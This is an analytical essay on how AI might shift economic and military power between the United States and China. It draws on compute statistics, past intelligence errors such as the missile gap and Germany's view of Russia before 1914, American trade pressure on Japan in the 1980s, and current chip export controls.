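AI's effects on the American economy are still small and come mainly from the investment and stock-market booms, not from higher productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. This extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, roughly seven weeks of normal growth, because about three quarters of it went on imports. Adding the stock-market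 boom brings the effect to about 0.6 percent.

Furman left out any productivity gains, and describes the signs of them as "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve also judge the effect on productivity small so far. They think the recent pickup in American productivity probably has older causes, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

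These results are evidence against the view that the divergence has already begun. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because the feedback from output to labour can't start while people still do most of the work. Furman's finding about imports supports Davidson's view of trade, because the leader's boom is raising demand for equipment made in other countries.

The AI investment boom may grow much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the American projects planned through 2032 would cost about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways or the telecommunications boom took.

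### Computing power in the United States and China

The United States already has a large lead in computing power, the input that AI needs most. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's largest sites are also smaller than America's. One of them, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 were in China, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026).

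The American lead over China in AI computing power has been widening. The United States accounted for 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker. Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and the middle estimate would be about a third of China's total.

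A country's share of the world's AI computing power depends more on its recent purchases than on its older stock. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the past twelve months' purchases make up about 60 percent of all the computing power ever bought. A country that buys most of the new chips soon owns most of the total, but it could lose that position within a few years if its purchases fell behind.

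Companies, rather than the American government, own this computing power. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold over 70 percent of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and Google alone has about a quarter. They compete for customers at home and abroad, and Davidson expects such competition to spread the technology.

So far, America's lead in computing power hasn't produced an equal lead in AI capability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) put American AI infrastructure at about ten times China's, and private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, yet found no durable gap in capability. One reason is that running a model of a given quality became about 280 times cheaper in two years, so a country that was behind could soon afford what only the leader could afford before.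 During that time, humans did the research and published much of it, and Kokotajlo objects that neither condition would last.

The American lead in computing power has not shown up in total output. The United States has added about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, but China's economy is about 40 percent larger after adjusting for living costs and is still growing faster. The United States is much better placed if growth is limited by how much thinking can be done, but if the limit is factories, power stations and people who know how to run them, China is better placed than its share of chips suggests. Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI and superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up.

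## Misjudged power shifts and intelligence errors

A government deciding whether to resist a rival's rise has to rely on uncertain estimates, such as the number of chips smuggled into China. It acts on the shift in power it expects, which may be quite different from the one that occurs.

A state's analysts may misjudge the *level* of a rival's power today or its *growth rate*. They may also misjudge *conversion*, meaning how much of a growing economy turns into usable military power and how soon, or *intent*, meaning what the rival plans to do with its power.

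### Errors that invite attack and errors that delay a response

In Powell's model, a declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by more than a threshold, which is 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. If the rival's chance is 0.5 now and will be 0.65 in the next period, the jump is only 0.15 and peace holds. But if analysts underestimate the current chance by 0.1 and overestimate the next by 0.1, the jump looks like 0.35 and the declining state attacks. With the errors reversed, a real jump of 0.35 looks like 0.15 and the state does not attack.

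Overestimating a rival's present strength can therefore discourage a government from attacking, because an attack looks hopeless, but overestimating the rival's future strength can encourage an attack, because waiting looks hopeless. Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, a study of 88 uses of force since 1945, accepts that exaggerated fears can prevent wars by making leaders cautious.

Underestimating a rival leaves less time to respond. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Five months later President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb. An earlier warning would have given the United States more time to arm, but also to consider attacking, so a late response isn't always worse.

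### Germany's view of Russia before 1914

Before the First World War, German leaders considered Russia weak but expected it to become very strong, the most dangerous combination in the model. *The Perception of Power* (Wohlforth, 1987) traces what European officials believed about Russia in these years. After Japan defeated Russia in 1905, the German government thought for years that Russia was too weak to fight. A passage from the article, reprinted in Roads to the Great War's *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021), describes how this view changed. During the crisis over Austria's annexation of Bosnia in 1908–09, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told his Austrian counterpart that such a good opportunity for war was unlikely to return. In October 1913, Kaiser Wilhelm II still thought Russia would be no worry for six years, because he had heard that the Tsar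 considered war impossible until then.

By May 1914 Moltke was much more pessimistic. Russia's economy was growing, and its government had adopted a four-year rearmament plan, the "Great Programme". Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years but that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies. He wanted German policy to bring about an early war.

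Nobody can know whether Moltke was right about 1917, because the war came first. Russia's revolution that year followed nearly three years of fighting, so it is weak evidence of how strong Russia would have been in peace. Wohlforth notes that the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, later dated the end of Russia's inferiority to Germany and Austria to 1917 or even 1918, so Moltke's timetable had some basis. The clearer errors were about conditions in 1914. An Austrian staff report had rated Austria's chances in a war against Russia alone as "in no way unfavorable", yet by September 1914 the Russians had driven the Austrians out of much of Galicia. The German war plan allowed about six weeks to defeat France before Russia could bring its full strength to bear, but Russian armies entered East Prussia in less than three.

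Germany became alarmed suddenly, although Russia had been recovering for years. Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, attribute this to *anchoring*, the habit of adjusting a first estimate too little. They argue that leaders hold on to an outdated view of a rival until a shock such as a war changes it, and that they update their view of their own country more often than their view of others. They adjusted standard capability figures for these habits and compared the results with German diplomatic documents from 1871 to 1914. The adjusted figures matched the documents better than the raw ones, especially on the timing of parity with Britain and the anxiety about Russia. The evidence is limited because it covers only one country in one period. But the mechanism matters for the commitment problem, because a recovery spread over nine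 years could have looked to Berlin like a much faster shift.

Wohlforth's evidence also weakens some of the statistical work on power and war. The capability index used in a well-known study gave Russia 18 percent of world power, but officials' beliefs implied a weaker Russia and a stronger Germany. If Russia's share is lowered to 10 percent, a figure Wohlforth admits is somewhat arbitrary, and the difference is given to Germany, the study's measure of how concentrated power was before the war rises from 0.208, near the lowest value on record, to 0.244, about average. The finding that equality went with war in the twentieth century then loses much of its support. Wohlforth similarly criticizes Doran's turning points, which put Russia's low in 1894, when most observers thought it was gaining strength, and Germany's peak in 1902, several years before German confidence was highest.

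### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For the next four years many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a dangerous Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains an internal review from 1968, records how the official estimates changed:

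| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers probable by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |

Even the last figure was somewhat high, so the 1960 forecast was at least five times too high. According to one of these forecasts, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, every member of the board that approved it thought a force of more than 200 unlikely, but that ceiling was far above the actual size.

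American analysts understood the missile quite well because they could monitor its test flights. They had almost no evidence about production and deployment, but decided this did not mean there were few missiles. They assumed that a country able to build such a valuable weapon would build it steadily and in large numbers. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model. The Soviet Union could have built more, so the analysts' mistake was about its intentions and how much of its capacity it would convert into missiles.

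Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact, according to a history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Institutional interests also affected American estimates. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile budget, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. British analysts had much the same raw evidence and were more accurate about ICBMs but less accurate about shorter-range missiles, so neither country's assumptions were reliably better.

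New sources settled the question of the missile gap. The first fully successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap favoured the United States by 1961 and probably by 1959.

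By then the Soviet missile and satellite successes had led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The exaggerated estimates led to an arms build-up but not to an attack. This fits the model, because Americans overestimated the current Soviet force as well as the future one, and a nuclear war would have destroyed far more than the United States could gain by striking first.

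### How large was the Soviet economy?

In the late 1950s American officials also feared that the Soviet economy would overtake theirs. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told Congress in 1959 that the gap would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 if Soviet industry kept growing 8 or 9 percent a year. John F. Kennedy, running for president in 1960, put Soviet output at 44 percent of America's and warned that it might reach 60 or even 90 percent. If the whole Soviet economy had grown 8 percent a year and the American one 3 percent, Soviet output would have reached 71 percent of America's in 1970 and passed the 80 percent threshold for parity by 1973.

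On the CIA's later figures, Soviet output rose only from about 48 percent of the American level in 1961 to 51 percent in 1969. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg 2018) describes how the slowdown surprised specialists. In January 1964 the CIA announced that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 percent a year in 1962 and 1963, compared with 6 to 10 percent in the 1950s. Bad harvests explained part of the fall, but the recovery was limited, partly because the country was running out of underused rural workers to move into industry. Dulles had extended a trend without asking what sustained it, and many forecasters did the same when they expected Japan to overtake the United States.

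A longer dispute concerned the size of the Soviet economy. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an American senator, accused the CIA of believing it was three times its real size and misinforming presidents for decades, and he wanted to abolish the agency. Comparing the Soviet and American economies is difficult because the Soviet Union had no market prices. According to GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, the CIA converted roubles into dollars by what each could buy, the kind of adjustment used for China today.

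The relative size of two economies depends on whose prices are used to measure them. Suppose one country makes 10 cars and 2 tanks a year and another makes 2 of each. If a tank costs twice as much as a car, the second economy is 43 percent as large as the first. If a car costs twice as much as a tank, it is 27 percent as large. No single figure is the true one, but the CIA used a sensible compromise, the geometric mean of the results in Soviet and American prices, which would be 34 percent here.

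The CIA estimated that Soviet output was about 58 percent of America's in 1975, while Maddison later estimated that it peaked at about 45 percent around that year. If Maddison was right, the CIA's estimate was nearly 30 percent too high, a serious error but far smaller than Moynihan's factor of three. Trachtenberg adds that a country as poor as some critics claimed could never have built the Soviet armed forces. MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, reports that an outside review in 1991 criticised the comparison of the two economies but found most of the agency's reports on Soviet growth "accurate, illuminating, and timely".

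The CIA did report the Soviet slowdown, finding that industrial growth fell from 8.6 percent a year in 1956–59 to 6.7 percent in 1960–63, when official Soviet figures were about two percentage points higher. Its later estimates of growth for the whole economy, quoted in The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated*, fell from 4.0 percent a year in 1966–75 to 2.2 percent in 1981–84. The article defends the CIA but concedes that the agency's attempts to tell 2.0 percent growth from 2.5 percent were false precision.

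Analysts who misjudge a rival's output will also misjudge how long it can sustain its armed forces. Suppose the Soviet military cost the equivalent of 8 percent of American output. That would have been 14 percent of Soviet output by the CIA's estimate of the economy's size and 18 percent by Maddison's, but 41 percent if the economy was only a third as large as the CIA thought. The military would pose the same immediate threat in all three cases, but in the last the government could hardly sustain it.

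The effect on American policy is harder to establish. Trachtenberg thinks that fear of Soviet growth played a major and perhaps decisive part in the 1960 election, after which Kennedy's government tried to raise America's own growth rate. Moynihan blamed the overestimates for the debts that the United States ran up to pay for arms in the 1980s. But James Noren, a former CIA economist, argues in *Watching the Bear*, a volume edited by Haines and Leggett, that American spending would have been much higher without the agency's estimates of Soviet defence spending. The CIA published the volume, and his claim cannot be tested. Military planners probably cared less about a 30 percent error in output than about the missiles and tanks that satellites could count.

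### Iraq in 2003

Overestimates like the missile gap can lead to an invasion as well as to weapons programmes, as one did in Iraq. In October 2002 an American National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if left unchecked. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

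Western intelligence overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion partly because it had underestimated them earlier. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq was much closer to a bomb than analysts had thought, and analysts were determined not to miss a hidden programme again. Saddam Hussein had also obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons, and analysts took this as a sign that he was hiding something. The expectation of a quick American victory also contributed to the war. Debs and Monteiro argue that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it against countries that aren't arming.

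### Would better intelligence prevent war?

Lebow finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the uses of force since 1945. His earlier study found that states that started wars since 1648 won only about half of them and achieved their political goals in only about a quarter. These figures suggest that many attackers would not have gone to war if they had foreseen the outcome. Lebow acknowledges, however, that he looked only at errors that led to war. Leaders may misjudge their rivals just as often in crises that end peacefully, so his figures don't show how often miscalculation causes war. Hindsight also makes it easier to find a miscalculation behind a failed war than behind a successful one.

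Lebow doubts that better information would help much, because leaders often had it and ignored it. The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports his view. United Nations inspectors had returned to the country before the invasion, and the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported that March that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Lebow therefore puts less weight on better procedures than on challenging the assumptions leaders bring to a decision.

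Good intelligence can prevent the wars that Fearon traced to private information, but not those caused by a commitment problem, in which both sides already agree about the odds. In 1914 a German spy in Sukhomlinov's office might well have confirmed Moltke's forecast that Russia would be much stronger by 1917. Accurate reports on how fast Russia could mobilise, how weak Austria was and whether Britain would fight would have been more likely to restrain him. Intelligence about present conditions can show an attacker that victory will be harder than it looks, but intelligence about a future power shift helps keep the peace only when the shift turns out to be smaller than feared.

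The missile gap is the strongest example of intelligence working well. Satellite photographs corrected the estimate of Soviet missiles, so American officials could plan against the actual force. But photographs could settle the question only because missile launchers are large and stand in the open.

### What a rival can see of AI progress

Data centres and power stations are about as visible as missile launchers, and trade figures and company accounts show much of the spending on chips. A rival can also test any model that a company releases. It cannot see algorithms, unreleased models, or how much those models speed up research.

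Rivals may not be able to see the larger part of a leader's growth. A rival might correctly estimate that the leader's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, but not know whether better algorithms multiply what each chip can do by 3 a year or by 10. After two years, the chips alone would have raised the leader's capacity about sixfold. Better algorithms would bring the total increase to 56-fold in the first case and 625-fold in the second, but the data centres would look the same from above. The two totals differ by a factor of about 11, and the 1960 missile forecast was wrong by a similar amount.

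A fixed delay in releasing models hides more capacity when progress is fast. With a six-month delay, unreleased models have about 1.4 times the capacity of those the public can test if capacity doubles every year, and about three times if it grows tenfold a year.

Public statements may not settle the question. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. On 29 November The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement,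 meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in its recent gains.

The two accounts can both be true. The lab had released newer models in between, and AI can contribute a lot to progress without yet making it faster than the previous trend. "A major factor" is also imprecise. But a foreign analyst reading the October account would see steady progress, while one reading the November account might see the start of a rapid acceleration. Companies have reasons to overstate or understate acceleration, since investors like to hear about it and regulators may not. Even an honest lab may find it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of more chips.

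In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, considers how China would interpret an American project to build superintelligence. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that American companies could keep Chinese spies out. If AI research took months or years to accelerate, China would probably have time to notice. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost entirely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

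Two of Delaney's reservations suggest that China may underestimate the effects of advanced AI. More influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might invest in other designs and be unprepared if language models succeed. Stealing a lab's secrets is also easier than predicting what a new technology will do, so Chinese analysts could know exactly what the models can do and still misjudge the consequences. Delaney's impression of Chinese opinion is an outsider's, and the other evidence is mixed. The government's 2025 AI Plus plan set targets for spreading AI through industry and public services, not for building superintelligence, but the Chinese company DeepSeek says its goal is AGI.

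Scepticism would make an early attack less likely, but it could end suddenly. If Chinese leaders kept a low estimate, as German leaders did with Russia, a single striking demonstration might persuade them that years of progress had happened at once, leaving little time to arm, negotiate or catch up. Their next estimate might then be far too high, like the American forecast of 500 Soviet missiles two months after Sputnik.

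## Economic containment: Japan in the 1980s and its contrasts

American pressure on Japan in the 1980s is the leading candidate for peaceful economic containment that worked. The United States limited Japanese exports, pushed for a stronger yen and imposed tariffs, and in the 1990s Japan stopped catching up. It is unclear whether the pressure caused the slowdown, or whether the same methods would be as safe against a country that isn't an ally.

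### A rival that never reached parity

The American futurist Herman Kahn predicted in 1970 that Japan's GDP would pass America's around 2000, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *China Could Outrun the U.S. Next Year. Or Never*. In 1979 the Harvard sociologist Ezra Vogel published *Japan as Number One*. *What Happened to “Japan as Number One”?* (Yoshimori and Green, 2016) reports that the book shocked Americans and that Japan's strong growth in the 1980s seemed to confirm it. In a 1995 book, the journalist Eamonn Fingleton still expected Japan to overtake the United States by 2000. That forecast assumed the dollar would fall to about 65 yen, according to *Fingleton’s 1995 rebuttal of the “basket case Japan” story*.

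These comparisons depended heavily on exchange rates. The Dupuy Institute's *Where Did Japan Go?* (2018) puts Japan's GDP at 71 percent of America's in 1995 and 25 percent in 2017. The dollar averaged about 94 yen in 1995. At the September 1985 rate of 240 yen, the same Japanese output would have equaled about 28 percent of America's. American pressure for a stronger yen therefore made Japan's economy look larger in the figures that alarmed Americans.

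Maddison's figures, adjusted for living costs, put Japan's economy at about 40 percent of the size of the American economy in 1990. If Japan had kept growing 5 percent a year and the United States 3 percent, Japan would have reached the 80 percent threshold for parity only around 2026. So the United States was putting pressure on a country that was gaining quickly but still decades from overtaking it.

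### From car limits to shop regulations

In 1981, while Congress was considering import quotas, the Japanese government agreed to limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. A limit like this raises prices, and the exporter keeps part of the increase. For example, a hypothetical carmaker that sells 100 cars for $6,000 each and spends $5,000 building each one makes a profit of $100,000. If a limit cuts its sales to 85 cars and scarcity raises the price to $6,600, its profit rises to $136,000. Japanese firms also began shipping larger and more expensive models and built factories in the United States, where the limit didn't apply. Honda opened one in Ohio in 1982 and Nissan one in Tennessee in 1983.

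In the Plaza Accord, reached at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 22 September 1985, the United States, Japan, West Germany, Britain and France agreed to bring the dollar down. Frankel's *The Plaza Accord 30 Years Later* reports that the dollar had climbed 44 percent against other major currencies in five years. The American trade deficit had also reached a record. The five countries privately aimed for a fall of 10 to 12 percent. The dollar fell from 240 yen just before the meeting to about 200 at the end of the year and about 155 the following summer.

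Japan took part willingly in the Plaza Agreement. In *The Plaza Agreement and Japan*, Ito (2015) describes how Finance Minister Noboru Takeshita asked for stronger wording in the communiqué and told the other participants that Japan could accept 200 yen to the dollar. In the week after the announcement, Japan sold $1.25 billion to push the dollar down, and the United States sold $480 million. Ito thinks the Japanese government hoped that a stronger yen would relieve the pressure on particular industries, but it didn't. Traders came to believe that Washington would use the yen as a weapon, and they pushed it higher whenever trade talks stalled. In April 1995, during a dispute over cars, the dollar fell to 81 yen.

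The most direct contest over technology was in chips. Japanese firms' share of the market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, rose from less than 30 percent in 1978 to about 75 percent in 1986. Under the Semiconductor Agreement of 1986, Japan promised to stop its firms from *dumping*, or selling at unfairly low prices, and to help foreign producers win 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*). The target was secret, according to Kunkel, a historian of the dispute.

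On 27 March 1987 President Reagan announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because, he said, Japan had broken the agreement. Kunkel calls them the first such American sanctions against Japan since the Second World War. The tariffs covered only about 0.35 percent of the roughly $85 billion of goods the United States imported from Japan that year. Reagan lifted some of them once the dumping stopped, and left them on $165 million of goods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microchip Talks Generate Heat but Little Else*.

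The foreign share of the Japanese chip market rose slowly, from about 9 percent in 1986 to 14 percent in 1991, and reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992. American computer makers paid 30 to 40 percent more for Japanese chips than before the agreement, according to *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, a paper by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that opposed the agreement. The computer makers organised against the anti-dumping rules and got them removed in 1991. Japanese firms lost their lead in memory chips during the 1990s, but mainly to South Korean competitors.

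The United States came closest to containing Japan's military power in the dispute over the FSX, a fighter aircraft that Japan wanted to design itself. In 1987 Washington persuaded Tokyo to develop the aircraft jointly, based on the American F-16. Critics in Congress then objected that Japan would use the technology to build up a civil aircraft industry. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush reopened the deal to guarantee American firms about 40 percent of the work and to restrict Japan's access to some of the software. The Senate came within one vote of overriding Bush's veto of stricter terms.

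The last large measure was the Structural Impediments Initiative, a series of talks from September 1989 to June 1990 about how each economy worked. American negotiators asked Japan to spend more on public works, loosen its limits on large shops and enforce its competition law. Japan promised 430 trillion yen of public investment over ten years. Japanese negotiators told the Americans to save more and cut their budget deficit.

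The United States asked Japan to invest more and make its shops more efficient, which a government trying to keep a rival small would be unlikely to do. Apart from the FSX terms, most of these measures were meant to help American companies sell more and to shrink the trade deficit. The Japanese case is a weaker test of containment than its reputation suggests, because the United States wasn't really trying to slow Japan's growth.

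### What slowed Japan down

Japan's growth averaged about 5 percent a year in the second half of the 1980s, after the Plaza Accord, and fell to between 1 and 2 percent after 1992. Stock and land prices rose three- to fourfold in a bubble between 1985 and 1989 and began to fall in 1990.

*Japan's Past Has Lessons For Beijing*, a 2010 *South China Morning Post* article, reports that many Chinese people blame the Plaza Accord for Japan's stagnation, but rejects that view. The Japan Times (2024) still calls the accord a crucial factor, alongside a technical slowdown and an ageing population. The argument for blaming the accord rests on interest rates. The Bank of Japan cut its main lending rate to a record low of 2.5 percent in February 1987 and kept it there until May 1989, partly to stop the yen from rising further. This cheap credit fed the bubble, and the bank then raised the rate to 6 percent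 by 1990.

VoxEU's *What should the US and China learn from the past US-Japan conflict?* argues the reverse. It holds that Japan's mistake was to resist the stronger yen Washington wanted, since accepting it would have allowed higher interest rates and a smaller bubble. This is oversimplified, because the United States also wanted lower Japanese interest rates. In an October 1986 deal that Ito describes, Japan agreed to cut its policy rate from 3.5 to 3 percent and spend an additional 3.6 trillion yen, and in return the United States accepted that the yen had risen far enough. American pressure therefore contributed to the bubble, though unintentionally.

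The West German mark and the yen both gained about 56 percent against the dollar between the eve of the Plaza meeting and February 1987. West Germany had no comparable bubble and no lost decade, so a sharp rise in the currency can't have been enough to cause Japan's troubles.

Events after 1995 also count against the American explanation. The US Treasury eased its pressure that year and helped bring down the yen, yet Japan's growth didn't recover. Japanese banks had been hiding bad loans, and in November 1997 a large bank and one of the four biggest securities firms failed. The government had tightened its budget that April, which VoxEU lists among the major policy errors. *Time of Troubles* does find that a strong yen brought on two recessions, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

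Demography explains a good part of Japan's long slowdown. The working-age population grew by about 0.9 percent a year in the 1980s and shrank by about 0.6 percent a year between 1995 and 2017. If output per worker had grown equally fast in both periods, this change alone would have cut annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. Demography can't explain the sudden drop in the early 1990s, which the bubble explains much better. Nau (2001), in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, adds that Japan concentrated on winning export markets and put off reforms at home. US pressure probably made a bad decade somewhat worse, but Japan's case doesn't show that a leader can choose to slow a rival's growth by several points a year.

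### Why nobody fought

Japan depended on the United States for its defence, hosting tens of thousands of American troops and relying on American nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union. Japan could still refuse trade demands, and from the late 1980s it often did, but it couldn't sensibly threaten force. Nikkei Asian Review calls Japan "a kind of U.S. protectorate" and a status quo power, and notes that the trade disputes took a dozen years to settle. The United States had no military reason to fear Japan. Nau puts more weight on the fact that both countries were democracies, which rarely if ever fight each other.

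The measures were also mild. Japan could have ignored all of them and lost only some sales, so there was little to fight over. Because the mild measures, the alliance and the shared form of government were all present, this case alone can't show which of them kept the peace.

Through CoCom, a Cold War committee, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Unlike Japan, the Soviet Union was neither a US ally nor a democracy, and it faced much stricter restrictions, yet they didn't lead to war. Both sides had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had its own oil and built its own tanks. Containment can therefore stay peaceful without an alliance, at least when the target can't win a war and doesn't need the withheld goods to survive.

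### The oil embargo of 1941

Forty years before the car limits, American pressure on Japan ended in war. In January 1940 the United States let its trade treaty with Japan expire, and that summer it restricted sales of aviation fuel. In the autumn, after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, it stopped selling Japan scrap iron and steel. When Japan moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. He may have meant only to ration oil, but officials refused to release the money Japan needed to pay for it. Britain and the Dutch government in exile, which controlled East Indies oil, joined the freeze, and Japan lost most of its oil supply.

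In 1941 Japan had less than two years' supply of oil in store. Each month it spent negotiating, it used up fuel that its navy would need in a war, so its leaders faced a deadline that no Japanese government faced in the 1980s. The American terms were also far harsher than in the 1980s, since Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from Indochina and from China, where it had been fighting for four years. Japan could get the oil it lacked by seizing the poorly defended East Indies, and it attacked Pearl Harbor largely to keep the American fleet from interfering.

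The embargo was only partly to blame for Japan's attack. Japan was already conquering its neighbours, and its planners wanted East Indies oil partly because they had long resented depending on American supplies. Without the embargo, Japan might have attacked later, or attacked only the British and the Dutch. But for leaders who would not give up their conquests, the embargo made waiting worse than fighting. It is therefore the clearest historical warning against denying a hostile power something it can't replace.

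### American chip controls on China

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. It has changed the policy many times since (see table).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Controls widened to close loopholes |
| May 2025 | Government announces that it will scrap a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports worldwide |
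| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences, with sales to China capped at half of sales to American customers |
| May 2026 | Guidance that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are |
| November 2026 | Licences required for large data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies |

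Lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe the 2023 changes in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) cover those of May 2025 and May 2026, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) covers the H200 decision. The cap at half of American sales comes from the rule in the Federal Register.

The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. Chinese companies had been using restricted chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that data centres serving them now need special approval to exceed the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule also extended licensing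 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Beijing called the controls "economic coercion".

The controls clearly limit chip exports to China. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips there, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Some of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The approved chips may not have arrived, since EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

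Some restricted chips also get past the controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. That is about a million chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. This total is within Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power and is more than the government approved.

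It is harder to say how far the controls have held China back. Much of America's sevenfold lead in computing power added since 2022 would exist without the controls, because American companies spend far more. Chip sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the lead amounts to only about two years. In a November 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, senators cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind. China's economy is still growing faster than America's, so at most the controls have slowed one input to future growth.

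American companies pay part of the cost, as they did in the 1980s. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over how to regulate chip sales. Computer makers forced a change to the Semiconductor Agreement within five years, and chip designers have at least as much to lose. Frequent policy changes also weaken the controls, because a Chinese company that can buy American chips this year but perhaps not next year has good reason to buy Chinese ones now, even if they are worse.

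### When the laggard controls the supply

A state that is behind in AI can also use economic containment against one that is ahead. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, and makes a similar share of the magnets. In April 2025, days after Trump announced large new tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Chinese magnet exports fell by about three quarters within two months, and Ford briefly stopped production at a plant in Chicago.

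In October 2025 China announced further controls, this time on goods made abroad with small amounts of its rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. The H200 decision came weeks later. Within seven months China had won concessions from a country that leads it in AI, faster than the United States achieved anything with Japan.

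This leverage weakens as other countries open mines and magnet factories, but an AI boom might strengthen it for a while, because robots need motors and most good motors need magnets. If robot production doubled every year, a stockpile equal to four years of current use would run out in less than two years.

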